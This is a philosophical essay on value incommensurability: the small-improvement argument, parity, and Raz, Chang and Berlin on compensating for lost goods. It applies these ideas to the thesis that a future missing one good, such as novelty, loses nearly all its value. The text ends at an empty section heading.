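# Value incommensurability and whether a lost good can be compensated

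## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Value incommensurability, a topic in moral philosophy and the theory of rational choice, concerns things that are each worth having but resist comparison. Neither seems better than the other, yet they do not seem equally good. The topic matters most to pluralists about value, who hold that several goods (commonly knowledge, friendship and happiness) are worth having for their own sake and cannot be reduced to one another. Many pluralists add that such goods are incommensurable. If they are right, it can seem to follow that no amount of the other goods would make up for the loss of one. Some writers on the long-run future hold a similar view, that a future without one important good would lose nearly all its value.

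The best-known example of incommensurability comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. As Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh (2025) present the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, since a slightly improved legal career would still not seem better than the musical one. Whichever career this person chooses, they give up something the other would have provided.

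Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, describes in *Value is Fragile* (2009) a future in which a civilisation has kept almost everything that people value, in enormous quantities, but has dropped novelty. It spends the rest of time replaying one superb experience. Yudkowsky judges this future to be dull and more or less worthless.

The future without novelty resembles Raz's choice on a very large scale. In both, one good is missing, and the remaining goods are of the wrong kind to replace it. But nobody thinks the lawyer's life is nearly worthless because it lacks the clarinet. If the repetitive future is nearly worthless, either incommensurability doesn't fully explain why, or the two cases differ in some way that matters.

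### What "losing a good" can mean

One difference is the kind of loss. A city may close one of its two orchestras and have less music than before. Music may vanish from the world altogether. Or the only copy of a sonata may burn, while the total amount of music in the world stays about the same.

People would call each of these "losing" something good, but they raise different questions. If one orchestra is gone, it makes sense to ask how much of something else, such as theatre, would make up for it. That question hardly applies to the burnt sonata, because another sonata may be better and still not be that one. If music disappears altogether, goods that depended on it, such as dancing, may disappear too.

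Raz's lawyer gives up a musical career but can still go and hear other clarinettists play. In the future without novelty, there is never any novelty for anyone. Judgements about lost careers, burnt manuscripts or dead friends are therefore weak evidence about the total absence of a good, until someone shows that the difference between these kinds of loss doesn't matter.

### Goods, bearers and rankings

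In this report, a good, or value, is something worth having for its own sake, such as friendship but not money. A bearer of value is the particular thing that people compare, such as a career, a life, or a whole future. Bearers usually contain many goods, so a claim about two goods in the abstract implies little about the bearers that contain them.

Ruth Chang concludes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, some of their instances may be comparable. Her example is happiness and the pleasure of eating. The happiness of a good romantic relationship adds more to a life than a favourite dessert does, but the best meal of a lifetime may well add more than the happiness of getting birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance. Ranking the two values in the abstract would require comparing every such pair in every possible circumstance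 and then somehow combining the results. So we cannot tell from the incommensurability of novelty and pleasure alone how a future with little novelty and a great deal of pleasure compares with some other future.

Comparisons also need a respect in which they hold, which Chang calls the covering consideration. A stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball, full stop; it has to be greater in length, or in mass. Likewise one career may beat another for financial security while the two remain incommensurable as sources of purpose. For Raz's careers the covering consideration is roughly overall goodness as a career, and for futures it is overall goodness as a future. (Someone who finds that a future scores zero for novelty has not yet asked how good it is.)

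An ordinal ranking only puts things in order, while a cardinal ranking also gives the distances between them in some unit. The word "incommensurable" goes back to the Pythagoreans' discovery that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is still plainly longer, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) points out, so two things can be ordered without a common unit.

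Cardinal scales also differ in whether they have a meaningful zero. Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) contrasts a thermometer with a yardstick. The Fahrenheit scale has no meaningful zero, so 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F, whereas a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Fractions of a quantity make sense only on a ratio scale, like the yardstick's. This matters for fragility because "nearly all of its value" is a fraction.

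Monists hold that all values reduce to one, while pluralists hold that at least two values cannot be reduced in this way. A hedonist, for example, is a monist who takes the one value to be pleasure, so the beauty of a painting counts only through the pleasure it gives viewers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that almost everyone accepts that many different things are good. The dispute is over whether their goodness comes from one basic value or several. G. E. Moore recognised many good things but was a monist at the most basic level, because he thought they all shared a single property of goodness in varying degrees.

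### Six uses of "incommensurable"

Philosophers of value do not agree on what the word "incommensurable" means. Chang's 2013 article separates six uses:

| Use | What it means | Example from Chang |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | The world cannot fully realise both values together | Justice calls for punishing a criminal whom mercy would forgive |
| Irreducible | The two values are not aspects of some single value | Beauty and pleasure, if there is more to beauty than the pleasure it gives |
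| Trumping or discontinuous | Any amount of one value, or any amount past a threshold, outranks every amount of the other | The use of one's limbs, against eating chocolate |
| Non-substitutable | A gain in one value cannot make up for a loss in the other | A thrilling job in a city far away from one's friends |
| Lacking a common unit | No cardinal scale measures both values | Pleasure and fairness: it makes no sense to call fairness 20 units more valuable |
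| Incomparable | No positive value relation holds between the two items | Two paintings with no ranking in beauty, though they do have one in market value |

Chang recommends reserving "incommensurability" for the lack of a common unit. This report instead uses Andersson and Hsieh's definition, on which two bearers of value are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This is slightly wider than incomparability, the last row of the table, which rules out every positive relation between two bearers. The wider definition also covers bearers that stand in some positive relation other than better, worse or equally good. Chang has proposed one such relation, parity, which holds when two things are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

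The definition is in terms of ranking because compensation is a matter of ranking. A loss is compensated when the outcome that contains it is, all things considered, at least as good as the outcome without it. We can ask whether this is so without a unit of value, just as we can see that a square's diagonal is longer than its side without a unit that measures both in whole numbers.

Of the six rows, non-substitutability comes closest to the claim that a lost good cannot be compensated. Showing that two values are incommensurable in some other sense does not show that neither can make up for the other. Justice and mercy, for example, may conflict in a case where mercy is clearly the better choice. Trumping implies a definite ranking, so it does not count as incommensurability as defined above.

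There is one real link between the rows. Chang holds that where no common unit measures two particular values, neither can replace the other "without remainder", so some value is lost whichever option one takes. Chang adds that this is so even where one option is better all things considered. The lack of a common unit therefore makes the lost good irreplaceable, meaning that nothing gained is the same kind of thing, but the outcome may still be better on the whole.

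### The fragility thesis

According to *Value is Fragile*, human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would leave the future with nothing, or almost nothing, of worth. One is the love of novelty, which the essay calls "boredom". Yudkowsky does not say this of every dimension.

The essay ties this claim to a prediction that the future will lack such goods unless the minds that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. The prediction is about what different kinds of minds would do. From here on, "the fragility thesis" means only the claim about how much value would be lost if a good were missing. The thesis could be true and the prediction false, or the reverse.

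The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines fragility more loosely, as the thesis that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would now find unacceptable. It compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly. "Unacceptable" is much weaker than "worthless", because people might well refuse to accept a future that had lost a third of its value.

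Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a stricter version in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay on how hard it would be to reach a future close to the best one achievable. They set the value of extinction at zero and that of a best feasible future at one, and they use gambles to measure everything in between. A future has less than half the value of the best one if and only if an even chance of the best future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They argue that, by this measure, a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. One of their examples, similar to Yudkowsky's, is a future made up almost wholly of identical, superb lives, which could lose most of its value if diversity of life matters morally.

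Moorhouse and MacAskill get these numbers, though, by considering only moral views that rank any two prospects. Their argument for fragility therefore cannot depend on incommensurability, so the fragility thesis may be true even if the argument from incommensurability fails.

### The inference in five steps

Yudkowsky does not argue from incommensurability either; the essay never mentions it. Still, someone who starts from pluralism and wants to reach fragility by that road would have to go roughly like this:

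1. Goods are irreducibly plural.
2. So they are incommensurable.
3. So no amount of the other goods makes up for one that is missing.
4. So a future that is missing one good has lost nearly all its value.
5. All this holds whatever values are, for instance whether or not they hold independently of anyone's attitudes.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is invalid as it stands. Chang argues this in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because the values that make for creativity in music are so different from those that make for it in painting. Then Mozart should also be incomparable with Talentlessi, an invented painter who has the same painterly values as Michelangelo but only to a very small degree. But Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so a difference between values cannot by itself make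 two things incomparable.

Monism also doesn't guarantee that everything can be compared. Chang notes that pleasure may be a single value and still come in forms as different as lying in the sun and hearing long-awaited good news. Pluralism gives step 2 some support, since most of the persuasive examples of incommensurability compare different values. But a pluralist can accept step 1 and reject step 2, or accept step 2 only for some pairs of futures.

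Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Suppose that a future without novelty, but rich in everything else, is incommensurable with a more modest future that has some novelty. Then the rich future is not at least as good as the modest one, so strictly speaking its other goods have not compensated for the loss. But the modest future is not better either. And since the incommensurability holds only between these two futures, a third future with even more of the other goods, and still no novelty, might be better than the modest one, which the words "no amount" are meant to rule out.

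The argument moves from a claim about ranking in step 3 to a claim about size in step 4. A loss can be small even if nothing compensates for it. Saying that a future has lost *nearly all* its value requires something like a ratio scale for whole futures. Anyone who holds that the values in those futures share no unit, or that the futures themselves have no ranking, needs to explain where that scale comes from. The two views don't quite contradict each other, since some futures may be very far apart in value even if others can't be ranked against each other, but they are awkward to hold together.

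As for step 5, pluralism is a claim about which things are valuable, and the encyclopedia's *Value Pluralism* entry describes it as independent of any particular metaethical view (a view about what values are). Step 1 is therefore neutral between metaethical views, but the later steps may not be. Yudkowsky's case relies heavily on the standard for a better future being physically represented in human brains and nowhere else, which many who believe in objective values would deny.

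The test of whether two outcomes have a ranking bears on step 2. Three tests bear on step 3: what counts as making up for a loss, what happens as the other goods increase, and whether one good outranks any amount of another. The test of how goods combine and its application to whole futures bear on step 4. The comparison of rival views about what values are bears on step 5.

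## Deciding what would count as making up for a loss

Suppose a town's only cinema closes and a clinic opens in the building. People in the town can no longer go out to see a film, and medical care does not replace that, so in one sense the clinic has plainly not made up for the cinema. But people who used to travel an hour to see a doctor can now walk there, and the town may be better off on the whole. In that sense, the clinic may well have made up for the loss.

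The two senses correspond to two standards, replacement and outweighing. The replacement standard requires a gain of the same kind as the lost good. The outweighing standard is met if the loss is compensated in the sense already defined, so that the outcome as a whole is at least as good. Gains may therefore outweigh a lost good even if it is irreplaceable.

A gain can also replace some of what was lost without fully making up for it. If a flood ruins a library's 10,000 books and the council buys 500 new ones, the town has books again, but it is still worse off than before the flood.

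Step 3 of the argument for fragility holds that no amount of the other goods makes up for one that is missing. This could mean that the other goods can't replace the missing one, which is nearly trivial for a pluralist, since more friendship is not more knowledge. It could also mean that they can't outweigh its loss, a stronger claim that a pluralist is free to reject. The argument needs the stronger claim, because if a future without music were better overall than a very good future with music, it could hardly have lost nearly all its value, even if music is irreplaceable.

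Whether something is irreplaceable also depends on how finely we sort things into kinds. A new cinema would replace the old one if people miss seeing films, but not if they miss the building where they had their first dates. On a fine enough description everything is irreplaceable, even a paperclip, because no other object is that very object. So we can infer little about how bad it would be to lose a good from the fact that it is irreplaceable.

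The political theorist Robert Goodin drew a related distinction in a 1989 article on theories of compensation. Some compensation gives people new means to their existing ends. For example, a wheelchair and an adapted car might let someone who has lost the use of their legs go on working and visiting friends. Other compensation leaves the old ends unmet and helps people pursue different ones, as when a bereaved family receives enough money for years of travel.

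A wheelchair is not much like a pair of legs, but it can substitute for them because both are means of getting around. A basic good has no substitute of this kind, because people want it for its own sake. If such a good disappears from the world entirely, no new means can achieve it, so any compensation has to consist of other ends. The argument for fragility has to show that other ends could never be enough.

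Whether a loss is compensated may also depend on who receives the compensation. As Chang notes in the 2013 article, John Rawls held that a benefit to one person cannot compensate another person for a hardship. This claim about fairness is important, and it could matter for futures in which some people go without a good while others have plenty. But it would apply even if pleasure were the only good, since ten units of pleasure for one person would still not compensate someone else for a toothache. It therefore doesn't support the idea that the loss of some *kinds* of good cannot be compensated.

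### Berlin on irreparable loss

Isaiah Berlin is probably the philosopher most closely associated with the view that choosing one great good means losing another. His 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" describes a world in which people face choices between equally ultimate ends, where pursuing some inevitably means sacrificing others. "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988) goes further, arguing that some great goods cannot exist together even in principle, so the idea of a perfect society that contains all of them is incoherent. Berlin added that every choice may bring an irreparable loss.

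Berlin allows that a loss he calls "irreparable" can still be outweighed. "Two Concepts of Liberty" discusses someone who gives up some of their freedom to reduce inequality, without making anyone else freer. Berlin insists that this is an absolute loss of liberty, and that it is a muddle to redescribe it as a gain in some other kind of freedom. But he accepts that a gain in justice, happiness or peace may compensate for the loss without undoing it.

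"The Pursuit of the Ideal" takes the same view of politics. It argues that values conflict, but that people can soften the conflicts by balancing claims and trading some liberty for some equality. That advice would make no sense if no gain in equality could ever outweigh a loss of liberty.

Berlin's claim is therefore about replacement. Chang reads him similarly, as using "incommensurable" to mean that values are incompatible. On that reading, the political lesson is that an ideology built around a single value is bound to sacrifice the others. Berlin also denied that all values fit on one scale, so there is no formula for deciding when a gain is large enough to make up for a loss, and in some conflicts there may be no answer at all. But he did not claim that no amount of other goods could outweigh a missing one, and it is a mistake to cite him for that view.

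### Regret over the lesser good

Another argument starts from how people feel after they have chosen well. Someone takes a thrilling job in a distant city, rightly judges that this was the better choice, and misses their friends. The regret seems reasonable, and it doesn't mean that the person secretly thinks the choice was a mistake. Bernard Williams, David Wiggins and Michael Stocker all discussed regret of this sort in connection with conflicts of value. The argument that others have drawn from their work goes roughly as follows:

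1. A is better than B, all things considered, and someone chooses A.
2. It is rational for that person to regret missing B.
3. If A had made up for B, there would be nothing to regret.
4. So A did not make up for B.

Money shows why step 3 is tempting. Someone who takes a £20 note over a £10 note has no reason to miss the £10, because the £20 will buy everything the £10 would have. When people do miss what they turned down, the better option must have lacked something the worse one had.

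This is right, but it shows only that B was irreplaceable. If "made up for" means "outweighed", step 3 is false in the cases the argument describes, because A is better than B by step 1. The person in the distant city regrets something even though their outcome is at least as good as the alternative.

Some philosophers resist this by tying the two standards together. According to the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they assume that wherever there is a true ranking, the gain in one value cancels the loss in the other. Regret after a correct choice would then be a sign that there was no true ranking. The entry notes that many commentators question this assumption, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept it. The clinic can be worth more to the town than the cinema was without cancelling the loss of the films, because people may still miss them. Ranking the two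 determines which one the town should have, which is a separate question from whether it will miss the other.

Regret doesn't require more than one basic good. Chang cites Stocker and Thomas Hurka for the point that a monist can make sense of it. Someone who picks what Stocker calls a "piquant better pleasure" may reasonably miss the languorous lesser one. A monist could also say that several properties, such as being beautiful and being true, have the same sort of value. The person would then miss the beauty, although there is no shortfall in value.

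James Griffin thinks people often mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a mother can save one of her two children, but only if she chooses which. The choice is terrible, and whichever child she loses is irreplaceable. But two kinds of good are not in conflict, because the life of a child she loves is at stake on both sides.

Henry Richardson accepts this about the moral considerations but thinks that incommensurability still explains the tragedy. In his view, to love someone is to cherish what is particular to them, so Sophie cannot represent the value of both children on a single scale. That may well be true of love. But it locates the incommensurability in the particular features of two children, and pluralists who want to draw conclusions about lost goods need it to hold between kinds of good, such as friendship and knowledge. It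 also doesn't rule out every ranking, since saving both children would obviously have been better than saving only one, even though each is irreplaceable.

So what survives of the argument from regret? It is good evidence that something valuable has gone, against anyone who thinks that a correct choice leaves no loss behind. It doesn't add anything further to the scales. An all-things-considered judgement that the job is better has already counted the missing friends, and to count them again because the person regrets them would be to count them twice. (If the regret is painful, the pain is a cost too, but an ordinary one.)

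The strength of regret isn't a good measure of how much value has been lost, either. People regret losing what they remember or can vividly imagine. If music disappeared, perhaps nobody would miss it a thousand years later, but few people would conclude that the loss had become smaller.

### Refusing to trade

People also refuse some trades outright. Joseph Raz imagined someone offering a person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would refuse and be indignant at the offer. Raz argued that this reaction is part of having such a relationship, and that it involves believing companionship and money are incommensurable. If so, the incommensurability is part of the good itself, which philosophers call constitutive incommensurability.

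*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) reconstructs Raz's reasoning and then attacks it. In this version, social conventions settle what it takes to be a friend, and one convention is that friends refuse to sell the friendship. The refusal expresses a high regard for friendship, so it must rest on some belief about how friendship and money compare. Friends clearly do not believe that friendship is worth less than money, or exactly the same. Raz thought they do not believe it is worth more either, because then they should be happy to pay cash for a friend, and they are not. The only belief left is that neither is better and they are not equally good.

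Raz had a second reason for denying that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason, and Raz thought that such people make no mistake. In his view, they have chosen a life that may be fulfilling in many ways, but they are not capable of companionship.

The simplest of Chang's objections to Raz is that someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend. Raz's account implies otherwise, because it requires friends to believe that the two cannot be ranked. We would worry much more about someone who was unsure whether the friendship was worth more than a dollar.

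Another objection is that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is incomparable with friendship, so believing that they are incomparable cannot express a higher regard for one than for the other. When people call a great pianist's performance "incomparable", they mean that it is vastly better than other performances. Chang suspects that Raz's argument switches between this figurative sense and the literal one.

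The argument about buying friends is no stronger. Someone may rank never exchanging friendship for money first, having the friendship second, and having the money third. This person would refuse either to sell or to buy a friend, even though they rank friendship above money. Raz conceded that such a ranking fits people's choices, but denied that it reflects how they value the two.

Chang adds that people may be reluctant to buy friends only because friends can't be bought, since money can't produce a shared history. But if a lonely yacht owner could trade the yacht to God for a past and a future with a real friend, the trade would be sensible.

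Whether preferring money is a mistake depends on what else a person's life contains. Chang describes someone who has the necessities of life but no relationships or luxuries, and who has an equal chance of gaining either. This person should choose friendship, but someone whose life is already full of loving relationships might do better to pursue some comforts.

A belief may also be false even if someone has to hold it. Chang's 1997 *Introduction* borrows a comparison from G. E. Moore. I cannot coherently believe that one of my present beliefs is false, but it may be. Similarly, even if friends had to believe that friendship and money are incomparable, they might be wrong. Raz could reply that there is no further fact, only how things stand for people inside or outside the practice of friendship. But then friendship and money would be incomparable for one person and comparable for another,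 which is a much weaker claim than that some losses are beyond compensation for everyone.

Raz's own account leaves plenty of room for one good to outweigh another. People who would never take cash to stop seeing a friend often move away for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant at the suggestion. Raz explained that companionship is one ingredient in a pattern of life and competes legitimately with the others. Refusing to sell companionship directly therefore does not show that a life with less of it and more of other things must be worse.

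Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion by another route. For Anderson, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, for example by loving, respecting or admiring it. Facts about value depend on what we have reason to do and feel. If we have no good reason to compare the overall values of two things, the comparison has no practical function and so no truth value, and the two things are incommensurable. Anderson thinks this happens when a comparison would be pointless (as in ranking all the artworks in the world), when it makes sense to leave a choice to whim, or when two goods play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them directly is incoherent.

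Suppose someone can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says that in ordinary moral thought, we consider what the person owes to their mother and to their friend, rather than comparing how much the mother's life and the friendship are worth. In Anderson's terms, goods like these have a *status*, and we respond to them by giving each its due.

Chang replies that comparisons which seem silly in the abstract often turn out to be useful. A charity may have to compare a Bach concerto with a Picasso nude when deciding whether to pay for a performance of the concerto or an exhibition of the nude. Artistic merit can be relevant to that decision without settling it. Similarly, I may be free to choose a dessert on a whim and still have good reason to compare the desserts for nutrition.

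Chang argues that Anderson sets too strict a standard for comparability. Two things can be comparable without a common unit, and without any duty to produce as much value as possible. A friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum, though no common unit measures both. We may be right not to treat mothers and friends as quantities to maximise, but it doesn't follow that their values can't be ranked.

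Chang seems to have the stronger argument, with two qualifications. The first is that Chang's own view of friendship and money also casts doubt on compensation. Chang suggests that a close friendship may be "emphatically" better than a million dollars, meaning that it would stay better however many dollars were added. If that is right, no amount of money would make up for losing the friendship, even though the two can be ranked. Whether any good outranks others in this way has to be tested separately.

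The other qualification is that Chang takes "money" in these arguments to stand for mere market goods, such as a new car or a luxury cruise. Even if no number of cruises could compensate for a lost friendship, some quantity of knowledge, beauty and happiness might. In the futures that matter for fragility, the remaining goods include things like these.

### How firmly people hold that no amount would do

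Psychologists have studied these refusals in experiments. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, took up Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability and predicted that people would condemn the mere act of weighing a "sacred" value against money. They define a sacred value as one to which a moral community gives infinite or transcendental significance, ruling out comparisons and trade-offs. (This is already some distance from Raz, since a thing of infinite significance would rank above money.)

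For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected those with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food or a house, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights for orphans. On a 1-to-7 index of moral outrage, the taboo trades averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. The libertarians expressed little outrage at either.

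The researchers also asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing if they had just gone through the list of taboo trades, averaging 5.68 and 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.35 and 4.48 when the request came first. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely thinking about such trades made people feel tainted, but they acknowledge that the list may instead have made the threat seem more real.

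The second experiment is more revealing about compensation. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, Robert could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver, or spend the $1,000,000 on equipment and salaries. This was the taboo trade-off, of a life against money. In the other version there was one liver and two dying boys, which made it a "tragic" trade-off, of a life against a life. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The participants' average outrage, again from 1 to 7, was as follows:

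| Robert's decision | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

In the taboo case, people thought less of Robert if he deliberated for a long time, even when Johnny lived, whereas in the tragic case they thought better of him for it. People evidently object in some cases to the act of weighing itself, much as Raz and Anderson would expect.

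People were very sure that Johnny should come first, and they resented hesitation because the answer seemed so obvious. If they thought a life and a million dollars could not be ranked, they should have been fairly tolerant of either decision. The figures therefore fit Chang's view of friendship and money better than Raz's.

Research on how hard people find such choices suggests the same thing. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a 2001 study by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, who compared choices among commodities, currencies and "noncommodities" such as friendship. Participants tended to choose noncommodities, and they found it easiest to choose between a noncommodity and a currency. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people were applying a rule rather than calculating a trade-off. If the two had seemed incommensurable, as Raz's two careers do, one would expect the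 choice to have been hard.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, more directly tested the idea that *no amount* would do. They studied "protected values", which people say they would not sacrifice for any benefit, however large. In the first of seven experiments, they asked 50 students whether each of 13 actions, such as felling all the trees in an old-growth forest, could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. In 57% of cases, the students said that it never could.

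The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would justify the action. They thought of one for 53% of the values they had just declared absolute, but changed their answers for only about 10% of the protected values. In a later experiment with 63 people, one group had to challenge half of the items. In that group, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for the challenged items and stayed about the same for the rest.

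The refusals weakened further when harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, cut child malnutrition by half but drive a wild plant extinct. Some answered that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm. Yet in 43% of these cases, the same people approved it when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. Approval fell to 7.5% when the chance was one in ten.

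Anyone who gave the harm infinite weight should reject any risk of it, however small. But people may treat a one-in-ten-million chance as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran a final experiment that also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values were sensitive to the amount of harm as well as its probability, and Baron and Leshner describe such values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

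In later experiments, people with protected values again seemed to care little about quantity when the choices were posed one way, but they cared about it more than other people did when the choices were posed another way. How the choice is described matters too. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

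Not every such value is fragile, though. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019) questioned 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda. Their willingness to fight and die averaged 6.61 out of 7 for values they held sacred, against 3.8 for other values. Six months later, the set of values they held sacred had barely changed. These were unusual people, and nobody in the study asked them for counterexamples, but the results are a reason not to assume that everyone would back down after a few questions.

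Baron and Leshner found that most of the exceptions people allowed to values they had called absolute were cases of replacement, which does not show that they believe in compensation. In the experiment with 63 people, there were 51 cases in which someone challenged a value that they had at first called absolute. In 20 of these, the benefit they named was more of the same thing, such as saving many species at the cost of a few. The earlier questions had been about trades of like for like, which may have suggested this kind of answer. In only nine cases did they name a benefit of another kind, and in 18 they could think of nothing. Someone who would give up two species to save twenty may still believe that nothing would compensate for the loss of every species.

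The refusals are no better as evidence for the other side, because they are mostly about actions. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that one should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would make no difference to any forest. They are also more reluctant than other people to destroy one forest to save several. If they cared only about how much forest there is, they should want to save the several. "No benefit could justify doing this" is therefore a different judgement from "no benefit could make the outcome as good". The fragility thesis depends on the second, because it is about how good a future would be, however it came about.

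## Testing whether the two outcomes can be ranked

We can learn little from people's regrets and refusals about how two whole outcomes compare. Philosophers use a more direct test of whether two things can be ranked, called the small-improvement argument. They start with two things, neither of which seems better than the other, then imagine one of them slightly improved and ask whether it now seems better than the other.

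Applied to Raz's two careers, the argument goes as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The same legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either, which makes them incommensurable.

If two bags of flour weigh the same, adding a spoonful to one makes it heavier. Likewise, if the two careers were equally good, a small pay rise would make the legal career better. Since it doesn't, the careers were not equally good.

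The pay rise only rules out the two careers being equally good. Premise 1 is that neither career is better, and the main evidence for it is that neither *seems* better to people who think carefully about the choice. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether this evidence is good enough.

Raz published the example in 1986, but the idea is older. In decision theory it is an objection to the assumption that, given any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the objection in 1954, and in 1958 Duncan Luce presented a version he credited to Howard Raiffa.

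### Running the argument on a loss

Suppose a virus spreads around the world, and its one lasting effect is that nobody in this generation or any later one can enjoy music. But the research it prompts adds ten healthy years to everyone's life, and people spend the extra time on friendship, reading and sport. Call this the quiet world, and call the world in which the virus never appeared the musical world.

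If the virus had brought no benefits, the quiet world would be worse, because it would be the musical world with something good taken away. The two outcomes can be incommensurable only if the one with the loss is also better in some way, so the comparison has to include the ten extra years.

Some people will think that one of these worlds is obviously better overall, so they already have a ranking. Those who can't say which is better can imagine a slightly improved quiet world, in which everyone lives one more healthy week. This world is better than the original quiet world. If it still isn't better than the musical world, then the two original worlds were not equally good and, by the small-improvement argument, they are incommensurable.

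A week of healthy life may be too small an improvement to test this reliably, because the quiet world could have been worse than the musical one by about a fortnight of healthy life without anyone noticing. We can also try adding a whole year, or improving the musical world instead by giving it better composers. If none of these changes lets us rank the two worlds, it is unlikely that they were nearly equal to begin with.

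The test can also go wrong if we don't specify the respect in which we are comparing the two worlds. Someone may think about culture when they picture the music and about health when they picture the extra years, and then report that neither world is better. But the worlds can be ranked in either respect, since the musical world is better for culture and the quiet world is better for health. People taking the test need to use a single covering consideration throughout, such as overall goodness as a world to live in.

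Another mistake is to conclude that two outcomes can't be ranked because they have no common unit. Even if no number of songs is worth exactly one year of life, the world would clearly be better off if it lost a single style of folk song and got rid of malaria. The test result is positive only if the outcomes can't be ranked.

### Four explanations of a positive result

Someone may avoid these mistakes and still get a positive result. Philosophers have explained such results in four ways, which have different implications for a lost good.

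Raz's explanation is that the two things are incomparable. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) describes this as the view that it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. Raz thought no other relation was available. If that is right, once we have described the music in one world and the extra years in the other, there is nothing more to say about how the worlds compare overall.

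This makes the choice between them hard to justify, even though a great deal may be at stake on both sides. Chang argues that people can only be justified in choosing one option over another if the two are comparable in the respect that matters. If the two worlds are incomparable, someone who could stop the virus would have no justification for stopping it or for letting it spread.

Chang's own explanation is that the two things are on a par. To show that there could be a relation besides better, worse and equally good, Chang imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person finds that neither tastes better and declares them incomparable. We would reply that the bowls are equally good, a relation this person has overlooked. Chang thinks most philosophers have made the same kind of mistake by recognising only three relations.

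This only shows that a fourth relation is conceivable. Chang argues separately that it exists, using a chain of gradually worse artists. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang even argues that we have good reason to think no bearers of value are ever incomparable. If the quiet world and the musical world are on a par, they can be compared, but neither is better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one thing is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. So one person might mourn the music and wish that the virus had never appeared, while another is glad of the extra years, and neither would be making a mistake.

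Derek Parfit held a similar view, that some things are only *imprecisely* equally good. In his example, a novelist and a poet compete for a literary prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but it doesn't follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. Parfit insisted that this imprecision would remain even if our words were precise and we knew all the facts.

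John Broome thinks vague words are the whole explanation, and James Griffin also appealed to vagueness. Some people are clearly bald, others clearly aren't, and for some there is no definite answer, even if we count their hairs. "Better" also has borderline cases, and on this view, whether the quiet world is better than the musical one may be one of them.

Broome explains this with "sharpenings", the different ways of making a vague word precise without misusing it. A sentence is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. One sharpening of "better" might give music enough weight against extra years of life to make the musical world better. Another might give it less weight, so that the quiet world is better. Each sharpening gives a ranking, but because these rankings differ, neither is definitely true.

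On this explanation, the small-improvement argument fails because premises 1 and 3 are not true. It isn't definitely the case that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one, but it isn't definitely *not* the case either. The two worlds would then not be incommensurable in the strict sense, which requires it to be false that either is better. (Broome uses the word "incommensurate" more broadly, to include borderline cases.)

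The last explanation is ignorance. Perhaps one of the worlds is better, or they are equally good, and we just don't know which. On this view, we have confused "I can't tell that this is better" with "this isn't better". We might be ignorant of ordinary facts, such as how much music helps people with depression. One way to check is to imagine someone who knows every detail of life in both worlds. If even they couldn't rank the worlds, the problem isn't a lack of ordinary facts, though they might still not know how much each good is worth.

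### Broome's case for vagueness

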